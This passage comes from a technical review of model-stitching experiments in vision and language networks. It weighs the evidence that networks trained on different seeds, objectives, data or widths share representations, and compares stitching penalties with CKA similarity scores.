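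The abstract describes this as stitching "without drop in performance", which overstates the result. For a receiver with 75% accuracy, a 5-point drop raises the error rate from 25% to 30%, which is a fifth more mistakes. But SimCLR's weaker features could by themselves explain a penalty of this size near the output, without any incompatibility. At the last cut, the result depends almost entirely on the quality of the sender's features, and SimCLR was 5 to 7 points less accurate than the other networks.

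On CIFAR-10, Bansal and colleagues stitched a SimCLR-trained ResNet-18 and a supervised one in both directions. The penalty never exceeded 3 points and was in the same range as for two supervised networks with different seeds, although the SimCLR-supervised pair had lower CKA similarity. This is better evidence than the ImageNet result because it has the right baseline, which is the penalty from changing the seed.

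Success in both directions means that each network's early layers supply what the other's later layers need to classify images. It doesn't mean that each could support the other's training task, because even when the receiver came from SimCLR, it ended in a linear classifier and the stitched network was tested on classification. A supervised sender might have discarded background details that help SimCLR tell two photographs of cats apart, and losing them would hardly affect classification accuracy.

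### Larger models trained on different data

The senders and receivers in these experiments had at least learned from the same images, but the large transformers that Mai and colleagues stitched in 2026 had not. The table gives more of their fMoW accuracies for DINOv2 (trained on images only) and SigLIP2 (trained on images with text). The self-stitched controls used the nonlinear stitch.

| Sender → receiver | Stitching layer | Cut after layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
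|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | nonlinear | 41.5% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | nonlinear | 50.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | linear | 54.3% | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | nonlinear | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | linear | 56.4% | 65.7% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | nonlinear | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

The linear rows are the closest to the 2021 method. At these three depths, a linear stitch between the two models always did better than the receiver stitched to itself, even though that control had the more flexible layer. So the success at these depths doesn't depend on the nonlinear stitch. But with a very early cut, after layer 2, a linear stitch from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 reached only 26.1%, against 51.7% for the nonlinear one.

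The controls are less convincing at layer 6. A linear classifier on the unmodified models reached 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2, and both self-stitched models did worse. A stitching layer that passed its input through unchanged would have avoided this loss, but the training evidently failed to find one, so beating these controls is a modest achievement. At layers 14 and 22 the controls exceed the linear classifiers, which makes the comparison fairer.

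Mai and colleagues suggest that early layers contain features specific to the model's training, while deep layers are more transferable. Bansal and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that early layers are the most alike. The lower accuracy of early cuts in the table doesn't show which view is right, because self-stitched models have the same pattern without any incompatibility between their parts. Difficulty in training the stitch would explain the lower accuracy at least as well.

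Some evidence also suggests that a stitching layer is not specific to one task. Mai and colleagues trained stitching layers to reproduce the receiver's final activations on 1.1 million general images, without task labels, and then fitted a linear classifier for each task. When they stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP2 after layer 22, accuracy on fMoW was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% when the stitching layer was trained on fMoW images. On a dataset of animal species, training on the general images gave slightly better results, whichever model came first.

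Stitched pairs also beat their controls on other classification datasets and in labelling the regions of an image. When the sender was CLIP, an image-text model weaker than the receiver, the stitched network performed worse than the receiver. All the models are vision transformers, so these results add evidence about differences in objectives and data, but little about differences in architecture.

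### Coarse and random labels

Bansal and colleagues also tested supervised networks trained on less informative labels. They trained ResNet-18 senders on CIFAR-10 images and stitched them into a receiver trained on the ordinary ten-class labels. One sender learned only to distinguish animals from objects. (The appendix lists five animal and four object classes and leaves out birds, presumably by mistake.) The other senders learned from labels that were 10%, 50% or 100% random. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten classes, a tenth of them are correct by chance, so the three sets were 91%, 55% and 10% correct. The fully random labels contain no information about the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

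The first half of the layers worked about as well as the receiver's own for every sender except the one trained on 100% random labels. In the later layers, label quality affected the penalty.

The first half of the animals-versus-objects sender worked well, so it must still carry differences that its labels did not distinguish, such as those between cats and dogs or ships and trucks. If its layers had kept only the distinction it was trained to make, the receiver could have done no better than to assign every animal to one animal class and every object to one object class. It would then have been right for two classes out of ten, or 20% of the images.

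But carrying information is easier than learning features. An untrained network also carries much of it, and we have seen that untrained senders do well at early cuts too. The sender trained on purely random labels had the same architecture, images and number of training steps, yet it was the one whose first half did not match the receiver's own. So the first half of a trained network does not automatically perform well. Correct labels aren't necessary for it to do so, since SimCLR uses no labels. The successful senders were all trained with a signal related to what the images show.

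These results are better evidence for shared early features than for shared representations throughout the network. Bansal and colleagues limit their summary to early layers and add that training details can affect later ones. They connect the finding to earlier work on features that are useful for many visual tasks, such as curve detectors. They also note that Lenc and Vedaldi had already found that certain early layers of a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, were compatible with AlexNet.

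The Anna Karenina scenario is plausible for late layers only if "successful" means successful at the same task. A network can be excellent at telling animals from objects without needing to distinguish cats from dogs in its last layers. The noisy-label result doesn't count against the scenario, which concerns successful networks, because a network trained on half-random labels is not very successful. The ImageNet result doesn't establish that the scenario holds across different tasks, since a stitch can most easily succeed without much similarity when the cut is late.

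### What the 2021 work showed about architecture

Csiszárik and colleagues credit Bansal and colleagues with showing that even very different architectures can be stitched, "e.g., a transformer with a residual network". But the preprint of Bansal and colleagues' paper, "Revisiting Model Stitching", reports no such experiment, even in its appendices. Its transformer result comes from stitching two transformers together. In its convolutional experiments, the sender and receiver had the same architecture, except in the tests with wider senders, where they differed only in width. The main text of the NeurIPS version describes the same experiments. Both versions list stitching across architectures as a limitation and call it "tricky" because the stitching layer must be chosen carefully.

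Networks with different architectures can be hard to stitch because their representations have different shapes. For a standard 224-by-224-pixel image, the grid inside a ResNet-50 shrinks in stages from 56×56 positions to 7×7, while a typical vision transformer keeps 14×14 patches throughout and often has an extra token that belongs to no patch. A 1×1 convolution cannot convert one grid size into another, so the experimenter has to resample the grid or use a more flexible stitch. If the stitched network performs poorly, the cause may be either differences between the networks or the conversion. It is also unclear which depths correspond when two networks have different numbers and kinds of layers.

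Lenc and Vedaldi had already encountered this problem when they mapped between convolutional layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that they had to interpolate between grids, and that this interpolation strongly affected how well the mappings worked.

### Joining different architectures

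To avoid the grid, McNeely-White and colleagues compared networks only at the layer just before the final classifier, where each image is represented by a single list of numbers. They used ten ImageNet networks, including several Inception networks, two ResNets, a MobileNet and two networks designed by automated search. For each ordered pair, they fitted a linear map from the sender's features to the receiver's, using the 1.3 million training images without their labels, and then applied the receiver's classifier to the mapped features.

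The median change in accuracy was −1.9% of the sender's own accuracy, and the worst was −11.6%. For a sender at 80% accuracy, the median loss would be about 1.5 percentage points. The largest losses occurred with the least accurate networks. An untrained sender reached at most about 5% accuracy, so a linear map cannot produce such results from arbitrary features. *Inception and ResNet features are (almost) equivalent* (Draper, Beveridge and McNeely-White, 2020) had earlier reported a similar linear relationship for one pair of these networks.

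As the previous section explained, a map that preserves the sender's accuracy exists at this layer for almost any pair of networks. McNeely-White and colleagues also prove this, and to avoid exploiting it they fitted their maps to the features rather than to the task. This is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the influence of the shared labels, because all ten networks had learned to separate the same 1,000 categories. If each network's features form a tight cluster for every category, a linear map that sends each cluster to its counterpart could preserve most of the accuracy, regardless of what the networks had used to form the clusters.

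Their face recognition test is less open to this objection, because the networks had not all trained on the same people. It compared four networks that spanned three architectures and three training datasets. The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person, using the sender's mapped features for one photograph and the receiver's features for the other. Accuracy fell by at most 1% with the map, and was close to chance without it.

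One network's accuracy fell only from 99.47% to 98.48% when it was mapped to another network's features, but its error rate almost tripled, from 0.53% to 1.52%. Even so, networks with different designs and training data clearly arrange faces in closely related ways at their output. Neither test measures how similar the layers between input and output are.

The evidence for joins in the middle of a network comes mainly from work on building efficient models. *Stitchable Neural Networks* reports that its method can connect convolutional networks with vision transformers. *ReStNet* (2025), a method for fitting networks to devices with limited memory, combines a ResNet-34 sender with a VGG-11 receiver. The combined network's accuracy rises from 94.01% to 95.09% as the allowed number of parameters grows. *ReStNet* also joins a ResNet-18 to a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that computes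 attention within local windows, on a small subset of ImageNet.

These hybrids can work well as classifiers, but they are evidence of compatibility only to the extent that the original weights stay frozen, because training the layers around the join can create compatibility. They would also need the controls from the 2021 work, especially an untrained sender of the same architecture. The claim that a trained convolutional network and a trained transformer share their intermediate features therefore has much less support than the same claim about two ResNets.

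### Do the networks make the same mistakes?

Another way to compare objectives is to leave the networks intact and look at their behaviour. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight self-supervised ResNet-50s (three of them SimCLR networks of different widths) with 24 supervised networks of many architectures. They also had over 130,000 responses from people who classified the same images.

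Their most relevant measure is error consistency, which asks whether two classifiers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies would predict. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5.

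Geirhos and colleagues compared self-supervised and supervised networks on images that are hard for networks, such as silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The two groups were as consistent with each other as networks within either group were, and far more consistent with each other than with people. Most self-supervised networks also tended to classify by texture rather than shape, as the supervised networks did.

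SimCLR was a partial exception. It performed much better on images with some distortions, including uniform noise and low contrast. It also relied somewhat less on texture, although one supervised network, Inception-V3, relied on it about as little. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether SimCLR's objective or its particular image alterations caused these differences.

Bansal and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with their stitching result, and broadly it does. But similar mistakes are only indirect evidence of similar internal representations. Some images may be difficult for any network that relies on texture, and κ corrects for overall accuracy, not for the difficulty of individual images. SimCLR was the exception, and Geirhos and colleagues found its distinctive behaviour on distorted images. The SimCLR senders had a low stitching penalty on ordinary test images, which does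 not rule out that kind of difference.

A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion as the shared errors. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) studies how well network activations predict brain recordings. It found no clear difference in the geometry of the prediction errors between a supervised ResNet-50 and three self-supervised ones, including SimCLR.

### Where the objective leaves a mark

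In the largest comparison, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 datasets. They checked whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The average correlation was 0.76, but consistency depended mainly on the training objective. Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best from one dataset to another, and those between image-text and supervised models carried over worst.

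Consistency differs from similarity, since two models can be consistently dissimilar. But similarity also varied with the training objective. Image-text models formed a distinct group on each of the three datasets that Ciernik and colleagues plotted, as did most self-supervised models, while models did not obviously group by architecture or size. Only image-text models had trained on the very largest datasets, so some of the effect may come from the training data rather than the objective.

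The weak role of architecture fits the results of McNeely-White and colleagues. The role of the objective need not contradict the stitching experiments, because the two kinds of study hardly overlap. Ciernik and colleagues compared representations at or near the output, where a stitch can succeed between very different networks. They did not measure the middle layers, where stitches are informative. CKA is also sensitive to every large difference in geometry, whether or not a later layer would use it.

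Ciernik and colleagues also found that the link between accuracy and similarity depends on the images. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, accurate models had similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of models were both accurate and dissimilar, perhaps because varied scenes offer several sets of cues that are each enough to classify the images. Bansal and colleagues ran their main test of different objectives on ImageNet too, so the low penalties they found do not show that accurate ImageNet models have similar overall geometry.

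## Replacing early layers with those of a better-trained or wider network

Most of the senders so far were about as accurate as the receiver, so the best result to expect was a stitching penalty near zero. Under the "more is better" prediction, early layers from a stronger network should improve a weaker one, making the penalty negative.

Bansal and colleagues note that there is no theoretical reason to expect this replacement to work. A network trained on few images might learn only simple features, such as whether the picture contains sky or horizontal lines, while one trained on many images might learn only complex features, such as a blue eye or a furry ear. The weaker network's later layers would then need the sky and line features as input, and a linear map might be unable to construct those from detectors for eyes and ears.

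### Three experiments on CIFAR-10

Bansal and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet-18, with separate experiments for data, training time and width.

In the data experiment, the senders had trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images, and the receiver, according to the main text, on 10,000. The 25,000-image sender improved the receiver. The choice of sender made little difference at the first few layers, but in the middle of the network, accuracy fell rapidly as the sender's training set got smaller.

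The training-time experiment stitched early layers from a network at 40, 80 and 160 epochs of training into the 80-epoch network. The layers from 160 epochs improved the 80-epoch network. Early layers also approached their final quality sooner than later ones, as Raghu and colleagues had reported in 2017.

The width experiment used networks with 0.25, 1 and 2 times the standard number of channels. Early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one. The reverse swap did not help, but its penalty was small at early cuts.

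Bansal and colleagues plotted these results as curves, and their text does not give the size of any gain. The direction of each effect is clear, but readers cannot tell from the text whether a better sender removes a tenth of the receiver's errors or half of them.

Two of the experiments also have complications that affect how to interpret the gains. The networks in the training-time experiment appear to be snapshots of a single run. If so, the sender and receiver share their first 80 epochs (or 40, for the earliest sender), and we have seen that networks that share early training can be compatible even without a stitching layer. The experiment would then test whether a representation drifts from its earlier form during training, but not whether independently trained networks learn similar representations.

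Part of the later sender's advantage could come from the learning-rate schedule rather than from longer training itself. A full run took 64,000 steps, and the learning rate (the size of the steps) was cut to a fifth after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. If 160 epochs correspond to the full run, the 80-epoch receiver was taken just when the first cut was due. The later sender, unlike the receiver, would then have trained with smaller steps, which let a network settle.

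The width result partly reflects the number of channels, not just the quality of the features. In the first stage, the quarter-width network has 16 channels, the standard one 64 and the double-width one 128. A linear stitch cannot create independent channels, so a quarter-width sender can give a standard receiver at most 16 independent numbers per grid position instead of 64, however good its features are. A double-width sender has more channels than the receiver needs, and its stitching layer has twice as many weights as a standard sender's. The width trend that Csiszárik and colleagues found is ambiguous in the same way.

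### One figure, three receivers

Bansal and colleagues describe the receiver in the data experiment in three different ways. In the main text, it is trained on 10,000 images. In an appendix on CKA, they cite the experiment's figure as showing that layers trained on more images are compatible with "the 5K model" and have a negative penalty. In another appendix, they cite the same figure for a receiver trained on the full dataset of 50,000 images.

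The main text is probably right, because in its version the senders include one trained on less data than the receiver, one on the same amount and one on more. The appendix on CKA would support the same conclusion, since a sender trained on 25,000 images also has more data than a receiver trained on 5,000. The other appendix would not, because its receiver is trained on all the CIFAR-10 training images and no sender can have more. That version could only show how much a worse sender hurts performance.

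### How much data each layer needs

Bansal and colleagues inferred from the rapid decline in the middle layers that each layer has its own sample complexity, the number of training examples it needs to work well. The first layers would need few images and the middle layers many. The researchers therefore predicted that one could train the layers that need few images on a small dataset, freeze them, and train only the rest on all the data.

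The main text and appendix again describe this experiment differently. According to the main text, the researchers trained the first three and last three layers, about half of the network, on 5,000 images and froze them. After training the remaining layers on the full dataset, they came within 2% of the original accuracy. The appendix lists five frozen layers (0, 1, 8, 9 and 11) instead of six and gives a gap of up to about 3%.

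The appendix also explains how they chose the layers. To find suitable early layers, they stitched a sender trained on 5,000 images into a receiver trained on the full dataset and picked the depths where the penalty was close to zero. To find suitable late layers, they reversed the roles, which shows how well late layers trained on 5,000 images work on top of early layers trained on the full dataset.

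Layers may plausibly differ in how much data they need, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because an untrained sender also does well at the first few layers. The small effect of training data there may only mean that the receiver hardly depends on what those layers have learned.

In the freezing experiment, too, the layers that are still trainable can adapt to the frozen ones, as in the fine-tuning test that did not distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one. The natural control would be to freeze the same five or six layers at random weights and train the rest. If that network also came within 2 or 3%, we could infer little from the original result about what the frozen layers had learned from 5,000 images. Without the control, we can conclude only that the remaining layers can be trained to work well with frozen layers that were trained on a tenth of the data.

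### Gains in both directions

Bansal and colleagues treat a negative penalty as a sign that the sender's representation is better than the one it replaces. Smith and colleagues tested this interpretation in 2025 by swapping sender and receiver. They used ResNet-18s trained to recognise either handwritten digits by their shape or backgrounds by their colour, and measured all accuracies on images where each digit always had the same background colour. The table shows their results for joins before the first residual block, averaged over five initialisations. The digit network's own accuracy was 97.8%.

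| Partner of the digit network | Partner alone | Partner's early layers in the digit network | Digit network's early layers in the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on matching digits and colours | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Trained on colours, with unrelated digits | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Trained on plain colour patches | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| The digit network itself | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

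Replacing the digit network's early layers with the colour-patch network's improved it from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the reverse replacement improved the colour-patch network from 68.6% to 98.5%. These gains can't both mean that the sender's layers are better, because each network's early layers would then be better than the other's. Smith and colleagues say that the first two partners also gain from the digit network at particular layers, but at this cut the first partner got worse and the second, already at 100%, had no room to improve.

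The last row is more damaging. Stitching the digit network to itself replaced its early layers with identical ones, yet accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points with the colour-patch sender, so at most 0.4 points can be due to the sender. Even the network with an untrained sender was more accurate here than the self-stitched network, probably because the digit network had learned to discard colour information, while random layers preserve it.

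Smith and colleagues conclude that the stitching layer does more than align two representations. They take the gain from stitching a network to itself as a challenge to the view that the layer adds no capacity, but another of their experiments suggests that the gain has a different cause. When they stitched a VGG19 network to itself using the kind of images it had trained on, its accuracy hardly changed. Its accuracy improved when they used images where colour also predicted the digit.

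So the gain seems to come mostly from the new data. The digit network had trained on randomly coloured backgrounds, and the stitching layer then learned from images in which colour indicated the answer. The colour-patch network had never been trained on digits, so almost any retraining on images with digits might have raised its 68.6%. The table has no self-stitched result for that network, so it cannot show how much of the gain in this direction came from the sender and how much from the stitching layer. Correcting for the stitching layer's share might remove the apparent contradiction.

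This limits how far the criticism applies to the 2021 experiments, where the stitching layer was mostly trained on images that the receiver had also been trained on. The criticism applies most to the data experiment. Bansal and colleagues say in general that they train stitching layers on the task's training set. If they used all 50,000 images here, the stitching layer added information from 40,000 images that were not used to train a receiver trained on 10,000. The training-time experiment is vulnerable for a different reason, because a partly trained network may benefit from any further training, including training a stitching layer.

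### Subtracting the stitching layer's own contribution

A self-stitched network provides a better baseline than the receiver alone:

$$\text{corrected penalty} = \mathrm{Err}(\text{stitched}) - \mathrm{Err}(\text{self-stitched})$$

In a hypothetical example, a receiver has an error of 12%. Stitching it to a stronger sender lowers the error to 9%, so the ordinary penalty is −3 points. Stitching the receiver to itself at the same depth, with the same type of stitching layer and the same training images, gives an error of 11%, so the stitching layer alone lowers the error by 1 point. The corrected penalty is therefore −2 points, and the sender accounts for at most 2 of the 3 points.

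Even these 2 points may not all be due to the sender, because a stitching layer can help one sender more than another. For example, a wider sender gives the stitching layer more weights to train. We would also need several seeds to know whether 2 points is more than the usual variation between runs.

A self-stitched network can also have a higher error than the unmodified receiver. If its error had been 13% in the example, the subtraction would attribute 4 points to the sender, more than the entire gain. Mai and colleagues saw something like this at layer 6, where the self-stitched models did worse than the unmodified ones. It is therefore safer to compare the stitched network's error with the lower of the receiver's own error and the self-stitched error.

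Bansal and colleagues' experiments include joins that come close to self-stitching, though they do not mention it as a control. In the training-time experiment, they stitched the 80-epoch network, among other senders, into the 80-epoch receiver. In the data experiment, one sender had trained on 10,000 images, like the receiver. If this sender came from a separate run, the join was not strictly a self-stitch, but it may be a fairer baseline than one, because a sender trained on more data would normally come from a separate run too.

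The informative comparison is therefore between different senders' penalties, rather than between one sender's penalty and zero. The data result holds up fairly well on this comparison, because in the middle layers senders trained on more data did better than those trained on less, with the same receiver and type of stitching layer. In the first few layers, all senders performed alike, so a negative penalty there would not show whether more data helps.

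Smith and colleagues also argue that stitching is unnecessary for judging quality, since the two models' accuracies can be compared directly. That comparison shows which model is better overall, but not where in the network the difference lies. The data experiment suggests that it is mainly in the middle.

### Better, or just different?

Gains in both directions can remain after correcting for self-stitching. Mai and colleagues tested DINOv2 and SigLIP2 on a dataset of animal species, with a cut after layer 22. SigLIP2 stitched to itself reached 87.3%, and replacing its early layers with DINOv2's raised this to 92.8%. DINOv2 stitched to itself reached 91.2%, and replacing its early layers with SigLIP2's raised this to 91.9%. The second gain is small, but on satellite images at the same depth both gains were over 2 points. There were two exceptions on a dataset of aircraft types, where one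 join after layer 14 did 0.5 points worse than the self-stitched receiver and one after layer 22 did 0.2 points worse.

Mai and colleagues explain the mutual gains by complementary strengths, with DINOv2 perhaps contributing more about visual structure and SigLIP2 more about meaning. If so, the gains are not contradictory, because each sender supplies something the other model lacks. But they then don't support the Anna Karenina scenario in the way Bansal and colleagues intended. If one network has a better version of the same representation, we would expect its layers to help the weaker network and the weaker network's layers to hurt it. A gain in one direction and a loss in the other is therefore better evidence for "more is better" than a negative penalty alone.

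The 2021 width experiment fits this pattern, although the number of channels may explain it. Mai and colleagues found something similar with CLIP. When CLIP's early layers fed the later layers of a stronger model, the stitched network performed worse than the stronger model. When a stronger model's early layers fed CLIP's later layers, the stitched network performed well. They suggest that a weak model's early layers may discard information that no later layer can recover, while the later layers of even a fairly weak model can use a rich representation.

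This is probably the best support for the prediction at larger scale. But the models differ in their objectives and training data as well as their quality, so it cannot show which of these made the stronger senders better.

### Small and large networks in one family

Engineers have also combined networks of different sizes to get intermediate models without training each one from scratch. *Stitchable Neural Networks* uses three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer with twelve blocks, and joins early blocks from a smaller version to later blocks from a larger one. After joint training, the smallest version reached 70.6% on ImageNet and the middle one 79.5%. Combinations of the two fell in between, reaching 72.6%, 76.5% and 78.2% with three, six and nine blocks from the middle version. A combination of the middle and largest versions reached 82.0%, practically the same as the 81.9% for the largest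 alone.

In these joins the sender is the weaker network, so "more is better" predicts that they fall short of the receiver. The reverse join, with early layers from the large network and later layers from the small one, is a more interesting test. Its results were less stable and generally worse. The paper attributes this to compressing wide activations into a narrower network, which loses information and makes training harder.

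This conflicts only superficially with the 2021 width experiment, where the wide-to-narrow direction was the successful one, because the two studies tested different things. Bansal and colleagues tested whether the stitched network beat its receiver, which is easier when the receiver is small. *Stitchable Neural Networks* looks for the highest accuracy at a given amount of computation. It also trains all the weights, because training only the stitching layers worked well for just some combinations. Its results are therefore weak evidence about whether the original representations were compatible.

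Later work in this tradition has mostly built on the successful direction. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing where to join networks, always uses the smaller network as the sender and treats the receiver's accuracy as an upper limit. This is a reasonable working assumption when the sender is weak, but it doesn't always hold, since the stitched models of Mai and colleagues outperformed both of their parent networks.

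Sanyal and colleagues also combined early blocks of the language model Llama 3.2 1B with later blocks of the 3B version, and fine-tuned the result. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored the overlap between its answers and reference answers. The score rose from 0.593 for a combination with 1.4 billion parameters to 0.645 for one with 2.6 billion, which used more of the larger model. Because the smaller model supplied the early blocks, this again doesn't test the main prediction.

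*Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025), which uses stitching to build ensembles of models trained on separate datasets, notes that replacing one network's connections with another's does not necessarily improve performance.

### Language models

The clearest apparent counterexample comes from Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They joined small and large models from three families with an affine map, at one pair of layers for each pair of models. The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of web text. A lower loss is better.

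| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Larger → smaller | Smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 4.21 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.73 | 3.28 |

In all three families, early layers from the larger model made the smaller one worse, and all six stitched models had a higher loss than the smaller model alone. For GPT-2, the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.35, which means the typical probability assigned to the correct next token fell by about a quarter.

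This result is less decisive than it looks because Chen and colleagues, to save computation, trained their maps to match the receiver's activations directly. A perfect match would give exactly the receiver's own loss, so this training could improve on that loss only by accident. The experiment shows that the match was imperfect, but not what a stitch trained on next-token prediction could have extracted from the larger model.

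Another of their measurements bears on why the joins fell short. When they mapped GPT-2 medium's activations into GPT-2 small's space and back, then ran GPT-2 medium's remaining layers on the result, the loss was 2.81, barely above the original 2.77. The smaller space could therefore hold nearly everything the larger model needed, but GPT-2 small's own later layers did much worse with the same mapped activations.

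One possible reason, raised by Bansal and colleagues, is that the weaker network cannot use some of the stronger one's features. But Chen and colleagues also trained the two maps to undo each other, which could have led the first map to keep information in directions that the smaller model doesn't use. The good round-trip result therefore doesn't prove that the smaller model received the information in a usable form.

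A linear map may also be too simple for this job. In *BridgeKV* (2026), a large language model processes the prompt and a smaller one writes the answer. Stitching layers translate the large model's cached keys and values, the stored results that a transformer uses to produce each new token. Purely linear translations "degrade sharply", so the system adds a nonlinear correction. If larger language models can improve smaller ones only through such a correction, the networks may share information without sharing the simple, linearly related features that the 2021 experiments tested for.

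## What a small penalty implies, and how it differs from similarity scores

A low stitching penalty shows that at least one map in the allowed family turns the sender's activations into inputs on which the receiver performs the task about as well as before. The trained stitching layer is one such map. Poor training of that layer can only raise the measured penalty, so it can't explain a low one.

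If the sender produces identical activations for two images, any network stitched on top of it gives both images the same answer. A low error therefore means that the sender rarely produces identical activations for images of different classes, and that one simple map followed by the receiver's later layers can tell the classes apart from those activations.

Much of what we might mean by "the same representation" doesn't follow. Recall the receiver with two activations, a₁ and a₂, which answers "cat" when a₁ − a₂ is positive. Suppose a sender has only one unit, d = a₁ − a₂. A stitching layer that turns d into the pair (d, 0) gives a perfect stitched network, but:

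- The activations differ. For a cat picture with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, the receiver's later layers get (2, 0) instead of (3, 1).
- The features differ, because the sender has no separate record of a₁ and a₂.
- The invariances differ, meaning the changes in the image that leave the activations unchanged. If a change adds 2 to both a₁ and a₂, the sender's activation stays the same and the receiver's own activations do not.

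The stitch also works in reverse here because the receiver can supply a₁ − a₂, so the networks can have all three differences even when stitching succeeds in both directions. Success in one direction also doesn't guarantee success in the other. A weaker network that bases its output on a₁ alone can take its input from the two-unit network, but it can't supply the a₂ that the two-unit network needs.

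*Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out that a stitch only has to produce a small set of activations that suffice for the behaviour. A successful stitch therefore doesn't necessarily show that two networks perform the task in the same way.

### Linear CKA

Bansal and colleagues compared their stitching results with CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues had proposed for neural networks in 2019. CKA involves no task and no trained layer. For two representations φ and σ of the same images, linear CKA is

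$$\mathrm{CKA}(\phi,\sigma)=\frac{\|\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\sigma)\|_F^2}{\|\mathrm{Cov}(\phi)\|_F\;\|\mathrm{Cov}(\sigma)\|_F}$$

Cov(φ, σ) is the table of covariances between each feature of φ and each feature of σ, and Cov(φ) is the same table for φ with itself. The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Equivalently, the score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, one for each network, of how similar each pair of images is according to that network. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change when a representation is rotated or rescaled by a single factor (see the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025).

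Stretching a single feature does change CKA. In the cat-and-dog example from the first section, the sender supplied (2a₂, a₁) to a receiver that required (a₁, a₂). If a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, CKA is 5/(√2 × √17) ≈ 0.86, although one matrix converts the first pair exactly into the second.

Irrelevant features can lower the score much further. Bansal and colleagues imagine adding 1,000 useless random features to a representation. To put numbers on this, let the original representation φ have ten uncorrelated features with variance 1, and let φ′ be φ plus 1,000 independent noise features, also with variance 1. The covariances between φ and φ′ contain ten ones and otherwise zeros, so the numerator is 10. The norms in the denominator are √10 and √1010. Adding the noise therefore lowers CKA from 1 to

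$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{1010}}=\sqrt{\frac{10}{1010}}\approx 0.10$$

The stitching penalty stays at zero because a stitching layer can copy the ten original features and give the noise zero weight. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the same effect algebraically and concludes that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

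The size of the noise matters more than the number of noisy features. If the 1,000 features had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, CKA would be 0.995. But if two networks share the same ten features and each also has just one feature that is unrelated to the other's and has a standard deviation of 10, CKA is about 0.001.

A similarity score can also be high when stitching fails. Suppose a network has ten features with variance 1 that are useless for telling cats from dogs, and an eleventh with variance 0.01 that separates them perfectly. A second network with only the first ten has a CKA above 0.9999 with the first, but when it is the sender, the stitched network tells cats from dogs no better than chance.

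### Where the measures disagreed in 2021

The table shows the CKA values and stitching results that Bansal and colleagues report for the experiments described under "Stitching connectivity between networks trained from different random seeds", "Stitching networks trained with different objectives, labels or architectures" and "Replacing early layers with those of a better-trained or wider network".

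| Networks compared | CKA | Stitching result |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | varies, can be 0 | penalty of at most 3 points |
| SimCLR and supervised, on CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer | penalty of at most 3 points |
| 5,000 and 25,000 training images | as low as 0 | more data improves the receiver |
| 0.25 and 2 times the standard width | 0.7 to 0.9 | greater width improves the receiver |
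| 80 and 160 epochs | similar (no figure) | longer training improves the receiver |

The two measures disagree most clearly in the second row, because there they both apply to the same pair of networks. In the third row they may apply to different pairs, because the paper is inconsistent about the receiver's training set.

A CKA of exactly 0 would mean that no feature of one network correlates with any feature of the other. That is unlikely when both networks have learned something about the same ten classes, so the zeros are presumably rounded. Networks with a CKA near 0 can still have much in common, as the example with one large feature shows. For the seed pairs, Bansal and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2021), who found blocks of layers whose representations differ between initialisations.

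The width values are hard to interpret without a baseline, and Csiszárik and colleagues provide a rough one. For networks with different seeds, they measured CKA between the receiver's own activations and those the stitching layer produced. Over ten pairs and all layers, CKA averaged 0.92 for ResNets and 0.88 for Tiny-10. The width values of 0.7 to 0.9 partly overlap the normal variation around these averages, so this row is weak evidence of a disagreement.

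They also tracked CKA while training a stitching layer ten times at one layer of Tiny-10. Each run started from the least-squares solution and continued with task-loss matching. CKA varied widely between runs and fell as the stitched network improved.

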